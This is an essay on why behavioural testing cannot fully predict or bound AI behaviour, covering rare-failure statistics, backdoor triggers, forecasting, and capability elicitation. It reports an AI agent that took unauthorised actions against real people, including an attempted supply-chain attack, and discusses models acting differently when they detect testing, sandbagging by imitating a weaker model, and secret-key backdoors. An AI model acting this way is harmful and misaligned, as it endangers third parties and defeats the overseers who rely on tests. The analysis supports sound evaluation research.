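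Peled and colleagues call combination locks "rather pathological". They show that for almost all machines with randomly chosen connections, a tester can find an error, if there is one, after a number of presses that grows only modestly with the size of the machine. In a random machine, any state that can be reached at all is usually only a few presses away. (How much confidence a random sample of tests deserves is a separate, statistical question.)

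But people don't connect machines at random, and they often build combination locks on purpose. Any program that does something special when the user types a password is a combination lock. The result about random machines gives some reassurance about accidental faults, but not about a designer who wanted to hide something.

### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block argued that someone could learn a system's whole observable profile and still not know whether it was intelligent. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than other people. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone says. He developed this view from Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries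 to tell which is which.

Block imagines programmers who list every possible typed conversation, up to an hour long, in which one party always replies sensibly. The list is finite because people can type only so much in an hour. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might use the answers that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the judge types a sentence, the machine picks a conversation that begins with it and prints the second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine picks a conversation that begins with those three sentences and prints the fourth, and so on. The machine can reply sensibly for the whole hour, but Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since its programmers did all the thinking.

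He supports this with a story about a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once, white against one and black against the other. The man copies each grandmaster's moves in the game against the other. We might think he was brilliant until we found out how he did it.

Nobody could build the conversation machine. Block considers a rough estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences and a hundred sentences in an hour, which gives 10<sup>1500</sup> hour-long conversations, while the observable universe has only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. He argues that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. That is a fair argument against a definition, but it gives us little reason to suspect that an actual machine that talks sensibly works from such a list.

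We can rule the list out if we know roughly how big the machine is. The list is another finite-state machine, with a different state for each possible conversation so far, and it would not fit in a galaxy. In 2007 the computer scientist Stuart Shieber used such a size limit to defend Turing's test as evidence of intelligence. Block had already discussed a similar proposal from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, to count sensible replies as intelligent only if the machine produces them without a search that grows exponentially. Block answered that anyone who adds a condition about the machine's inner workings has accepted his main point. That seems right if the condition is part of the definition of intelligence. But Shieber can use the machine's size merely as evidence, as a doctor can use a fever to diagnose an infection without defining infection as fever.

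Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, objects that Block has misidentified what the machine lacks. On this view, the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes, so Block's example supports a form of behaviourism. One way to develop the objection is to look beyond the typed sentences. If a fire alarm went off, Aunt Bertha would mention it or leave the room, while the machine would carry on as before. Anyone could notice this difference without opening the machine.

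In reply, Block could point to the robot described in his paper. Its senses, he argues, could register only a finite number of different inputs in a given time, so programmers could in principle list a suitable response to each sequence of sights and sounds. This robot would leave when the alarm went off. If it is still unintelligent, the reason can't be that it ignores its surroundings. A behaviourist could insist that the robot is intelligent, and it is hard to know how far to trust our intuitions about something so unlike anything we have met. Still, the robot seems a better example for Block than the typing machine, because a critic could find so little missing from its behaviour.

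We can predict what the machine will print without settling this dispute. If the machine stores one reply for each conversation so far, anyone with a copy of the list can predict every reply during the hour, whether or not they think the machine is intelligent. People who know Aunt Bertha are sure she is intelligent, but often have no idea what she will say next. But if we have only a record of one sensible hour and want to predict the next, it matters how the replies are produced. Aunt Bertha would probably go on talking or complain that she was tired, whereas the machine would have nothing left to print.

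## Does behaviour in testing show how a system will behave in new conditions?

Nobody could tell from the output of Block's conversation machine that its replies were about to run out. People who test AI models also have only a limited record of behaviour to go on.

Behaviour in testing can be a misleading guide to behaviour in new conditions for two reasons. A type of input that is common in use may be rare or absent in the tests. Or circumstances may change after testing, so that even an enormous sample contains nothing like the new situation.

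### How many tests does it take to find a rare failure?

Suppose a model goes wrong on one type of request, which makes up one in a million of the requests that users send. Testers draw their requests at random from the same mixture. Each draw misses the bad type with probability 0.999999, and if the draws are independent, we can multiply these probabilities together. For a type of input with frequency *q*, the chance that *m* tests all miss it is therefore

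(1 − *q*)<sup>*m*</sup>

| Number of tests | Chance that they all miss a one-in-a-million input |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 90.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 36.8% |
| 3,000,000 | 5.0% |

If a problem appears in one in a million tests, a company could run 100,000 tests and still have about a 90% chance of never seeing it. For a 95% chance of seeing it, the company needs about three million tests. In general, if *q* is the chance that a single test shows the problem, the company needs about 3/*q* tests. This is because the chance of missing the problem in *m* tests is (1 − *q*)<sup>*m*</sup>, which is very close to *e*<sup>−*qm*</sup> when *q* is small, and *e*<sup>−3</sup> is about 0.05.

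By the same calculation, if a model has passed 1,000 random tests, the testers can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 0.3% of requests. If it failed more often than that, it would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 1,000. Unlike Laplace's rule, this calculation needs no assumption about which success rates were likely before the testing began.

But at a billion requests a day, 0.3% is three million requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while companies' models answer billions a day.

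The calculation also describes the best case, since it assumes that the model fails every time it receives the bad type of request and that somebody notices each failure. If the model fails on only half of those requests, the testers need twice as many tests.

### Rare in testing, common in use

Users may also send a different mix of requests from the one the testers sampled. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Vishal Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that hardly ever encounters snow in its test drives, but whose buyer lives where it snows on nearly every trip.

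Srivastava represents this as a hidden switch that certain inputs, called triggers, turn on. On every other input, an unsafe system behaves exactly like a safe one.

Suppose it snows on one test drive in 10,000 and engineers make 1,000 drives. The chance that they never see snow is about 90%. Suppose also that one car is safe in all weather and another fails whenever it snows. If no snow falls, both cars produce the same test record, so the engineers have to give the same estimate of how often each would fail a buyer who always drives in snow. The true answers are 0% and 100%. If they say 0%, they are right about the safe car and wrong by 100 percentage points about the other. If they say 50%, they are wrong by 50 points about both. Any estimate is wrong by an average of at least 50 points over the two cars. Since this happens about 90% of the time, their expected error for at least one of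 the cars is 45 points or more.

Srivastava proves a general result of this kind. For testers who sample at random, the expected error in the worst case is at least

(*uL*/4)(1 − *q*)<sup>*m*</sup>

Here *q* is the frequency of triggers in testing, and *u* is their frequency in use. *L* is how much worse the system does on triggers than on other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the two cars, the published bound is about 23 points. The direct argument gives twice that, so the published bound is correct but could be stronger.

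An engineer who thinks of snow can test the system in it, so the result for random sampling is most worrying for conditions that nobody has thought of. Srivastava has a separate result for testers who choose each input based on earlier answers. In it, triggers are scattered at random, so that every input has the same chance *q* of being one, however cleverly the tester chose it. The expected error is then at least (*qL*/4)(1 − *qm*). This lower bound is tiny because random scattering makes triggers just as rare in use as in testing. If one input in a million is a trigger, the bound is at most one in four million.

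Triggers can be common in use and still escape a clever tester only if someone holds a secret. In Srivastava's third construction, whoever deploys the system has a secret key that generates triggers. Without the key, no practical amount of computing would find one. The proof depends on standard but unproven assumptions in cryptography. Srivastava also says that the bounds describe worst cases and do not imply that typical trained models contain such triggers.

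### Is the comparison with white-box testing fair?

Srivastava then gives a more hopeful result for testers with white-box access, who can use a probe that estimates from the model's internal activity whether the hidden switch is on. Suppose the probe is right 90% of the time both when the switch is on and when it is off. By the formula, testers would need about 62,000 samples from use and as many again from testing to estimate the failure rate in use to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. This number does not depend on how rare the triggers were in testing, so looking inside the model seems to remove the difficulty.

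However, only the white-box tester is allowed to take samples from actual use. If the black-box tester could take them too, that tester could run the model on them and count the failures, just as the car buyer could go for some drives where they live. By Hoeffding's inequality, which Srivastava also uses for the probe, about 740 samples are enough for the same accuracy and confidence.

So the theorem does not show that examining a system's internals predicts its behaviour better than observing it from outside. It does not cover the period before anybody has data from use, when a probe might be most useful. Probes may also be impractical to build in that period, because researchers normally build them from examples with the switch on and examples with it off. If triggers are so rare that testers never meet one, they will have no examples with the switch on.

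### Forecasting from near misses

Asking a model each question once shows only whether it passed that time. Jones and colleagues measure how likely it is to fail. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. If a model complies with a dangerous request once in every 100 attempts on average, that request's elicitation probability is 1%. Testers can estimate this probability by asking the same question many times. When the unwanted behaviour is producing a particular harmful sentence, they can also calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word.

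Most of the danger comes from the few queries most likely to make the model fail, and the probabilities for these queries rise as the number of queries grows. Suppose the most dangerous query in a typical hundred has a one in 100 million (10<sup>−8</sup>) chance of making the model fail, and the most dangerous in a typical thousand has a one in 10,000 (10<sup>−4</sup>) chance. The exponent has halved from −8 to −4. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in queries, the most dangerous of 10,000 will make the model fail one time in 100, and the most dangerous of 100,000 will do so one time in ten. Testers can forecast this after a thousand queries, without having seen the model fail.

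Jones and colleagues found that real queries often follow a trend of this form, though the exponent need not halve exactly. They had reason to expect this from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. According to the theory, the upper ends of many different distributions have one of a few simple shapes. The researchers assumed one of these shapes, fit it to the ten most dangerous queries in the test set, and extended the curve.

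They tried this on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, using a model to write 100,000 queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the most dangerous of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they give developers a false sense of security. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of using only the highest.

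Most of these experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, although a model could give the same information in many other words. The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment that collected whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, and searched them for a telltale keyword. They forecast whether any query would succeed more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases.

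The overall risk can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. If a million people each send a query with a one-in-a-million chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

This is better than we would expect from the sampling formula alone, but it does not overturn Srivastava's result. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same mixture, but they say attackers may adapt to the model and people may start using it in new settings. Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test set, while forecasts for a popular model may need to cover millions of times as many.

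The method also works only if the danger rises gradually from one query to the next. Srivastava's hidden switch has no effect without a trigger, so queries that lack one would have the same elicitation probability as in a safe model, and the trend would not reveal the danger. The forecasts were often accurate, which suggests that the models in these experiments mostly failed gradually, but someone who planted a password in a model would design it to fail abruptly.

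### The medical AI and the second drug

Forecasts of this kind are no help if circumstances change in a way no sample included. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what we could still predict if we knew everything about an AI's behaviour in its original circumstances. They treat the AI as choosing whatever it expects to work best, based on an internal model made up of beliefs about what causes what. They use this to describe its choices mathematically and do not claim that the AI literally stores such a model.

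Their example is an AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for a disease that blood pressure also affects. It has learned exactly how often each treatment works in patients with good blood pressure and in those with poor. The hospital now wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. Which treatment will it choose for them?

Suppose there are five equally common types of patient that nobody can tell apart. The table shows which types recover on each treatment without the second drug, and what two possible internal models predict when that drug is added.

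| Type | Blood pressure without the drug | Recovers without the drug (treatment 0 / 1) | First model, with the drug (0 / 1) | Second model, with the drug (0 / 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | poor | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | poor | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | good | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | poor | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
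| Share who recover | | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

Both internal models fit everything anyone has observed. Without the second drug, they match for every type of patient, and an AI with either model would choose treatment 1. With the drug, treatment 1 is still better under the first model, by 0.8 to 0.2, but treatment 0 is better under the second, by 0.8 to 0.4. No number of further observations of the original patients would show which model the AI has.

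The models agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already good. They disagree about the other three types because nobody has seen those patients with good blood pressure. The smith trying to predict what gold will do in a hotter furnace is in a similar position, though Bellot and colleagues do not discuss Locke. Everything the smith has observed is consistent with an inner constitution that would survive the extra heat and with one that would not.

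### When can we rule a decision out?

Bellot and colleagues also work out when behaviour does settle the matter. We can be certain that the AI will not choose a decision *d*\* if there is some other decision *d* that looks better in every internal model that fits the observations. In symbols, the condition is

min (expected result of *d* − expected result of *d*\*) > 0

where the minimum is over all those internal models.

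To see whether this rules out treatment 0 for patients on the second drug, we look for the internal model least favourable to treatment 1. Forty per cent of patients already had good blood pressure, so the drug changes nothing for them. Treatment 1 cures all of them (0.4 of all patients) and treatment 0 cures half (0.2). We don't know how the other 60% would respond, so in the worst case treatment 1 cures none of them and treatment 0 cures them all. The lead of treatment 1 is then 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4, which is below zero, so we cannot rule out treatment 0. The lead of treatment 0 in its own worst case is 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8, so we cannot rule out treatment 1 either.

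The answer would change if most patients already had good blood pressure. Suppose that 90% did, and that treatment 1 cured all of them while treatment 0 cured half. Treatment 1's worst-case lead would be 0.9 − (0.45 + 0.1) = 0.35. Every internal model that fitted the record would favour treatment 1, so we could be certain that the AI would not choose treatment 0 for patients on the second drug, even if nobody had tested it on them.

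This prediction about new circumstances is certain, and its only data come from watching the AI and its patients, but it depends on three premises about the AI itself. The AI must know the true effects of the treatments in the original circumstances, choose what it expects to work best, and aim at the patients' recovery. An AI that had learned to aim at something else, such as a good reading on a particular blood test, could have the same record. Bellot and colleagues show that if we know nothing about how the AI's real aim relates to the one we observe, we cannot rule out anything. If we know that at least 90% of the patients who recover also count as successes by the AI's own standard, we can still draw some conclusions, but the worst cases in the original example fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.64 and −0.82.

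We also have to know what the change will be. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that something about its patients' blood pressure will be different, and not how, no record of its behaviour can rule out any decision it might make. This seems right, since an AI that knows so little about its new patients could reasonably expect almost anything.

The hospital could let the AI treat some real or simulated patients who take the second drug and see what it does. Bellot and colleagues confirm that observing an AI in several environments narrows the range of internal models it could have. This test would settle the question about the second drug, but the hospital would face the same question with the next untested change.

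Some questions about an AI's beliefs can't be answered from its behaviour even if conditions stay the same. Under one common definition, a decision is fair if the person would have done just as well after the same decision had they belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that we can never determine from an AI's behaviour whether its decisions are fair in this sense according to its internal model, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same person in another group.

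### What a capable agent's choices reveal

Behaviour can reveal more about an AI that is good at many different tasks. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that we can work out how such an agent's environment behaves from the agent's choices alone. Their "world model" gives the probability of each possible next state, for each state the environment can be in and each action the agent can take.

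In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. Suppose a robot lives in a building with a sticky door that opens on some fraction of attempts. We tell the robot that it succeeds if it presses a red button and the door then opens on at most 30 of its next 100 attempts, or if it presses a blue button and the door then opens on more than 30. A competent robot will press the button that goes with the more likely result. If it presses blue, but switches to red when we raise the number from 30 to 40, the door probably opens on between 30% and 40% of attempts. Smaller steps between 30 and 40 would narrow this range. A bookmaker could similarly estimate how likely a gambler thinks a horse is to win by changing the odds until the gambler stops betting.

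The result applies to agents that are good at goals with many steps. Let *n* be the largest number of steps, and let δ be the agent's failure rate compared with the best possible agent, so that it succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often. If the true probability of some change is *P*, the error in our estimate of it is at most

√[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If a door opens 30% of the time and a robot has a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and about 0.007 for goals of 10,001 steps. So an agent that can carry out very long plans must have learned a lot about its world, even if it is rather unreliable.

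The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent always sees the full state and never chooses at random. The agent has to do well on every goal used in the proof, although Richens and colleagues found that this matters less in practice. They trained agents in an artificial world with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error in the recovered world model still shrank as the agents learned to handle longer plans.

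Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action, without planning ahead, its choices may reveal nothing about these probabilities. It can pick the action most likely to work without showing whether that action would work 90% of the time or 2%.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The result still holds for agents that sometimes choose at random, as long as their failure rate is below one half, and for agents that see only part of their environment. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that do not choose at random.

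The extension to partly hidden environments covers even an agent that sees nothing, because the goals are about the true state of the world and an agent can reach a goal without noticing. After pressing the first button, such an agent can do no better than wander at random until the right things happen. Cifuentes says that the result might fail if the agent also had to reach its goals quickly, and that an agent with goals about what it can see need not know the underlying world.

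### Why this does not solve the hospital's problem

The method recovers how the original environment works, and Bellot and colleagues assumed from the start that the AI knew this. Their two internal models agree about everything that happens without the second drug. The hospital therefore could not use this method to find out what its medical AI believes.

Richens and colleagues explain that adapting to a new environment takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. In a familiar environment, an agent can plan well if it knows how often low barometer readings and storms occur together. It needs to know what causes what only when somebody interferes, for instance by pushing the barometer's needle down. The second drug interferes with blood pressure in the same way.

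Even so, the theorem shows that we can learn something about the inside of an agent from its behaviour. If an agent can carry out long plans for many different goals, it must have learned how its environment works, whatever its internal parts look like. The theorem does not show where the agent stores this knowledge, whether it uses the knowledge to plan, or what it will do when the environment changes.

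### Can a test stand in for the real situation?

If a model behaves differently when it classifies a situation as an exercise, moving it from testing to use is a change of conditions. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents had access to the open internet, and AISI had switched off some safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes some of the agents taking sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the accompanying technical paper, which counts 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges. Only some of the 19 are described as targeting real people and organisations.

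In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means hiding malicious code in software that other people use. It created an account on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and tried to persuade a project's maintainer to accept its changes. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no harm from any of the 19 actions.

The model may have mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. According to the technical paper, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

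Asking the model beforehand whether it would attack a real person would not have settled how it would act, because a question about an attack is a different input from a task that tempts the model to attack. Good answers to the question are evidence about behaviour in the task only if whatever produces those answers also controls what the model does while working. Jones and colleagues similarly warn that a model's choices in their multiple-choice experiments on seeking power and avoiding shutdown might not match its behaviour in more open-ended situations.

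Anthropic ran a simulation of the incident with two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Both took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had, though still at rates the company found concerning. In every case, the model took harmful action only after stating that its environment was simulated. The newer models may therefore behave well towards real people, but the experiment could not show what they would do in a real environment because this one really was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about how far the results generalise.

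In a separate set of tests, AISI checked whether two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, would sabotage AI safety research. Neither tried to do so spontaneously, but AISI declined to conclude that models would never undermine such work in real conditions. It had tried only a limited number of scenarios, and it could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being tested.

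## Can a test show that a model lacks an ability?

A developer who cannot be sure that a model will behave the same way outside a test as inside one may prefer to argue that the model is unable to do serious harm. A model that cannot write a working cyberattack will not carry one out, whether or not it is being tested. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, find this reasoning in many safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. These cases often assume that a model probably cannot cause harm with a dangerous ability it has not shown in testing.

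The claim "this model can't write a working cyberattack" is a general prediction. It implies that the model would fail with any wording of the request, any tools and any amount of time, including in ways nobody has tried. The opposite claim is much easier to support, because one success is enough. CeSIA's *Limitations*, part of a textbook on AI safety, presents it as a core challenge that tests can confirm that a model has an ability but cannot conclusively prove that it lacks one.

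If a model fails to find a known flaw in a program, the testers record a zero whatever the reason. The model may be unable to find such flaws. The testers may also have stopped it too early, given it no way to run the program, or marked a correct answer wrong because it came in an unexpected format. Or the model may have refused the task or sandbagged, which means performing below its capability on purpose.

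Successes can mislead too. Jo and Wilson describe a theory from educational testing that allows for both kinds of error. A slip is a wrong answer from someone who has the necessary skills, and a guess is a right answer from someone who lacks them. Let *s* be the probability of a slip and *g* the probability of a guess. By Bayes's theorem, a success multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by (1 − *s*)/*g*, and a failure multiplies them by *s*/(1 − *g*). The table shows how a single result changes even odds.

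| Chance of a slip | Chance of a lucky guess | Probability of the ability after a success | Probability of the ability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 33% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 5% |
| 50% | 25% | 67% | 40% |

The top row might describe a hard programming task in a poor test. Hardly anyone writes a working program by luck, so a success is almost conclusive evidence of the ability, while a failure leaves a one in three chance that the model has it. The bottom row describes a multiple-choice question with four options, where neither result is strong evidence. So the asymmetry is strongest for tasks that are nearly impossible to do by luck but easy to fail for irrelevant reasons, and most of the abilities that worry people involve such tasks.

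### Does a model that always refuses have the ability?

The answer depends on what "ability" means, and researchers use the word differently. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training improves models' reasoning, defines a capability by the probability that a model solves a particular task with a limited amount of computation. If the probability is above a chosen threshold, the model can reliably solve the task. If it is almost zero, the task counts as impossible for that model. The model solves tasks between these two levels only sometimes.

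This definition gives testers something to measure, but showing that the probability is below one in a million would take millions of attempts, as with rare failures. The definition also implies that a model that always refuses a request is incapable of fulfilling it, even if it has all the necessary knowledge.

*Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) treats abilities as "multi-track dispositions to succeed". A disposition is a tendency that something can have without showing it, as a glass on a shelf is fragile even when nothing is breaking it. A multi-track disposition can show itself in several ways. On this view, a model that always refuses a task may still have the ability to do it, just as a glass wrapped in padding is still fragile.

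The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin give a more detailed account of this kind, in which a model has an ability if there are some conditions under which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". The conditions include the wording of the prompt, the tools available and the method for choosing each word from the model's probabilities. A model "tries" to do a task if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task, which does not require the model to want anything.

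Harding and Sharadin suggest a behavioural test of whether a model is trying to do a task. Suppose we ask a model for 23 + 34 and it answers 57. If it is trying to add, its answer should change when we replace 23 with 24, and stay the same when we ask for "the sum of 23 and 34" instead. If the user had first told the model to answer 57 to everything, it would still get 23 + 34 right, but its answer would not change with the numbers, so the correct answer would be no evidence that it can add. The same method can expose a model that has memorised the answers to a test.

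On this account, training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly makes it less likely to attempt them, without changing how well it would do if it tried. This fits the common experience that a cleverly worded prompt can get around a refusal.

On this account, it is also hard to establish that a model lacks an ability. Testers would have to show that there are no conditions in which the model reliably succeeds when it tries, and they cannot test every condition. They would also have to exclude every run in which the model was not trying. If it refuses 990 of 1,000 requests and fails at the other ten, only those ten failures count as evidence.

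Even those ten may be doubtful. If a model's sums were always one too high, its answers would change with the numbers and not with the wording, so by the behavioural test it would count as trying to add and failing. But it might be adding correctly and then changing the result. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour cannot always settle which explanation is best, and that researchers may need to look inside the model.

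### Scores that turned out to be too low

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the ARC-AGI-3 test in the standard set-up and 100% in a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). The test consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games.

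The two set-ups differ mainly in memory. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard set-up lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The earlier GPT-6 Astra had improved from 62.7% to 99.9% when ARC Prize made the same change. In the standard set-up, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. In the adapted set-up, it scored at least 96.7% however much reasoning they allowed.

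An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored just 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in the official set-up. The Decoder, a news site, attributes this to the model losing its reasoning after every action. OpenAI found the low scores puzzling because the model had solved an old problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. With the two settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six.

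ARC Prize defends the standard set-up as a fair way to compare companies' models through the same simple interface. That is reasonable, and 70.3% accurately measures how well GPT-6.2 Astra does under those conditions. But the model could do better, so the score was only a lower bound on its ability. Even the 100% is a lower bound on the model's general ability to learn new games, because the test contains nothing harder for it to fail.

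Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations in general can set lower bounds on what a model can do, but not upper bounds. In their main example, from 2024, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the memory flaws in one set of security tests. Other researchers then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. With it, the model exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt, and all of them when it could try several times.

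Elicitation means trying to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools or further training. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers have no principled way to tell when they have done enough. A model that nearly has all the parts of a skill might also learn the rest from material in its prompt, so testers can't safely conclude from its failure at the parts that it lacks the whole skill.

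Lower bounds also need some care. If a model answers 60% of the questions in a standard security test, we can expect it to do about as well on other questions from the same set. But real attacks do not come from that set, and Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model may do much better in practice than in the test.

### The colour-blind examiner

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues that no amount of elicitation would reveal the upper limit of a model's abilities, because the result also depends on what the examiner can perceive. The argument uses partitions. An agent's partition sorts all possible inputs into groups, so that the agent can tell apart inputs from different groups but not inputs from the same group. One partition is finer than another if it draws all the same distinctions and some more.

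A simple example uses four cards: a red 3, a green 3, a red 8 and a green 8. The examiner is colour-blind and sees only the numbers, so the examiner's partition has two groups, the 3s and the 8s. The examinee has a copy of all four cards. When the examiner holds up a card, the examinee must hold up one that looks the same to the examiner. Four people take the test.

| Examinee | Can tell apart | Reply to red 3 | Reply to green 3 | Reply to red 8 | Reply to green 8 |
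|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | colours and numbers | red 3 | red 3 | red 8 | red 8 |
| Ben | numbers only | red 3 | red 3 | red 8 | red 8 |
| Cal | nothing | red 3 | red 3 | red 3 | red 3 |
| Dee | colours only | red 3 | green 3 | red 3 | green 3 |

Ann and Ben pass because every card they hold up has the right number. Ben can't see the colours and takes the nearest card with that number, which happens to be red. Ann can see the colours but ignores them. Her groups subdivide the examiner's, so she can always tell which of the examiner's groups a card belongs to and give the answer for that group. The examiner sees nothing that distinguishes her from Ben.

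Cal can't do the reverse. The 3s and the 8s look the same to him, so he gives the same reply to both, and it must be wrong for one of them. Dee fails on the 8s too, although she can see colours and the examiner can't. So a failure doesn't show that an examinee is worse than the examiner overall.

Mahran proves two general results. An examinee that draws every distinction the evaluator draws can pass any test the evaluator can grade, as long as every input has an acceptable reply. An examinee that cannot tell two inputs apart will fail on one of them if the evaluator tries both and no reply is acceptable for both. Passing therefore proves that the examinee draws at least the evaluator's distinctions, but doesn't show whether it draws any others.

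Failing a test proves that an examinee cannot draw a distinction only if we assume that the examinee is cooperating. Mahran defines cooperating as passing whenever the distinctions an examinee can draw allow it. If Ann were not cooperating, she could hold up the red 3 every time and look exactly like Cal. A safety case that relies on behaviour alone to show that a model lacks an ability has to make the same assumption.

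Treating failure as a sign of concealment would make matters worse. In the original test, the examiner would accuse Cal and Dee, who are doing their best, and would miss Ann, the only one hiding anything.

A better examiner helps only partly. Suppose an examiner with full colour vision takes over and also requires the colours to match. Ann can now prove that she sees colours, if she wants to. But if she keeps holding up red cards, she fails on the green ones exactly as Ben does, and the examiner still cannot tell which of them is unable to see green.

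### What the theory assumes

Mahran assumes that an agent's reply depends only on what it perceives in the present input, not on earlier questions, and that the same input always gets the same reply. Mahran also treats distinctions as all or nothing, whereas a real model may almost confuse two inputs. Finally, Cal is guaranteed to fail only if the examiner tries both numbers, which is easy with four cards, but nobody can try every pair of prompts.

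Language models usually choose their words partly at random. Mahran treats the random number behind each choice as part of the input. If testers cannot control that number, an examinee like Cal might pass by luck. His best strategy is to hold up a 3 half the time and an 8 the other half, which gives him a one in four chance of getting one 3 and one 8 right. If the examiner shows him each card five times, his chance of getting all ten right is less than one in a thousand.

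The theory is about distinctions, which are necessary for competence but do not guarantee it. Suppose a model receives only the transcripts of two interviews, and the transcripts are identical although one speaker whispered and the other shouted. The model cannot tell which speaker whispered. We can be certain of this without a test because we know the transcripts do not record volume. But a system can also preserve distinctions without being competent, as a photocopier does when it reproduces an exam question it cannot answer.

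Half of the theory explains little about current language models, as the photocopier example shows. Mahran accepts that a system which can copy its prompt counts as telling all prompts apart. When such a system gets a question wrong, the cause is a lack of competence, and the theorem that exposes Cal does not apply. The argument about Ann still applies, and it is simpler than the mathematics around it. A stronger model could in principle give whatever answers a weaker one would. Mahran does not claim that models will do this or that it would be easy, since the stronger model would need to know accurately how a weaker one behaves, including its mistakes.

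If a model behaved exactly like a weaker one on every possible input, no behavioural test could reveal the difference, but the model would also never use its hidden ability unless somebody trained it further. The dangerous model is one that imitates a weaker model during tests and stops afterwards. Some input would expose it, but testers would have to find that input, as they would the code of a combination lock.

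### How probable can absence become?

Failures can still be good evidence. In the earlier table, a model that failed had a 33% chance of having the ability when slips were common and a 5% chance when they were rare. The purpose of strong elicitation is to make slips rare, so that a failure is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability.

Testers learn more from trying ten different set-ups than from running the same one ten times. If a model that has the ability still fails half the time, independently on each run, ten failures in a row reduce the probability that it has the ability from 50% to about 0.1%. But if a single fault in the set-up causes all ten failures, they provide no more evidence than one failure would.

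Further training can help rule out a hidden ability. Mahran summarises experiments on models that researchers had set up to withhold an ability. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on a few good examples often recovered the ability. Felix Hofstätter and colleagues found that prompts were enough to recover it on multiple-choice questions, but that on a programming task, one model recovered it only after further training. If such training changes nothing, a hidden ability is less likely.

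If the model does improve, the training may have taught it something new. Harding and Sharadin suggest looking at how much computation the training took, since a very small amount is indirect evidence that the model already had the ability. Barnett and Thiergart raise a different difficulty, which is that training needs examples. Nobody can supply examples of an undiscovered type of attack, so the method cannot rule out an ability to invent one.

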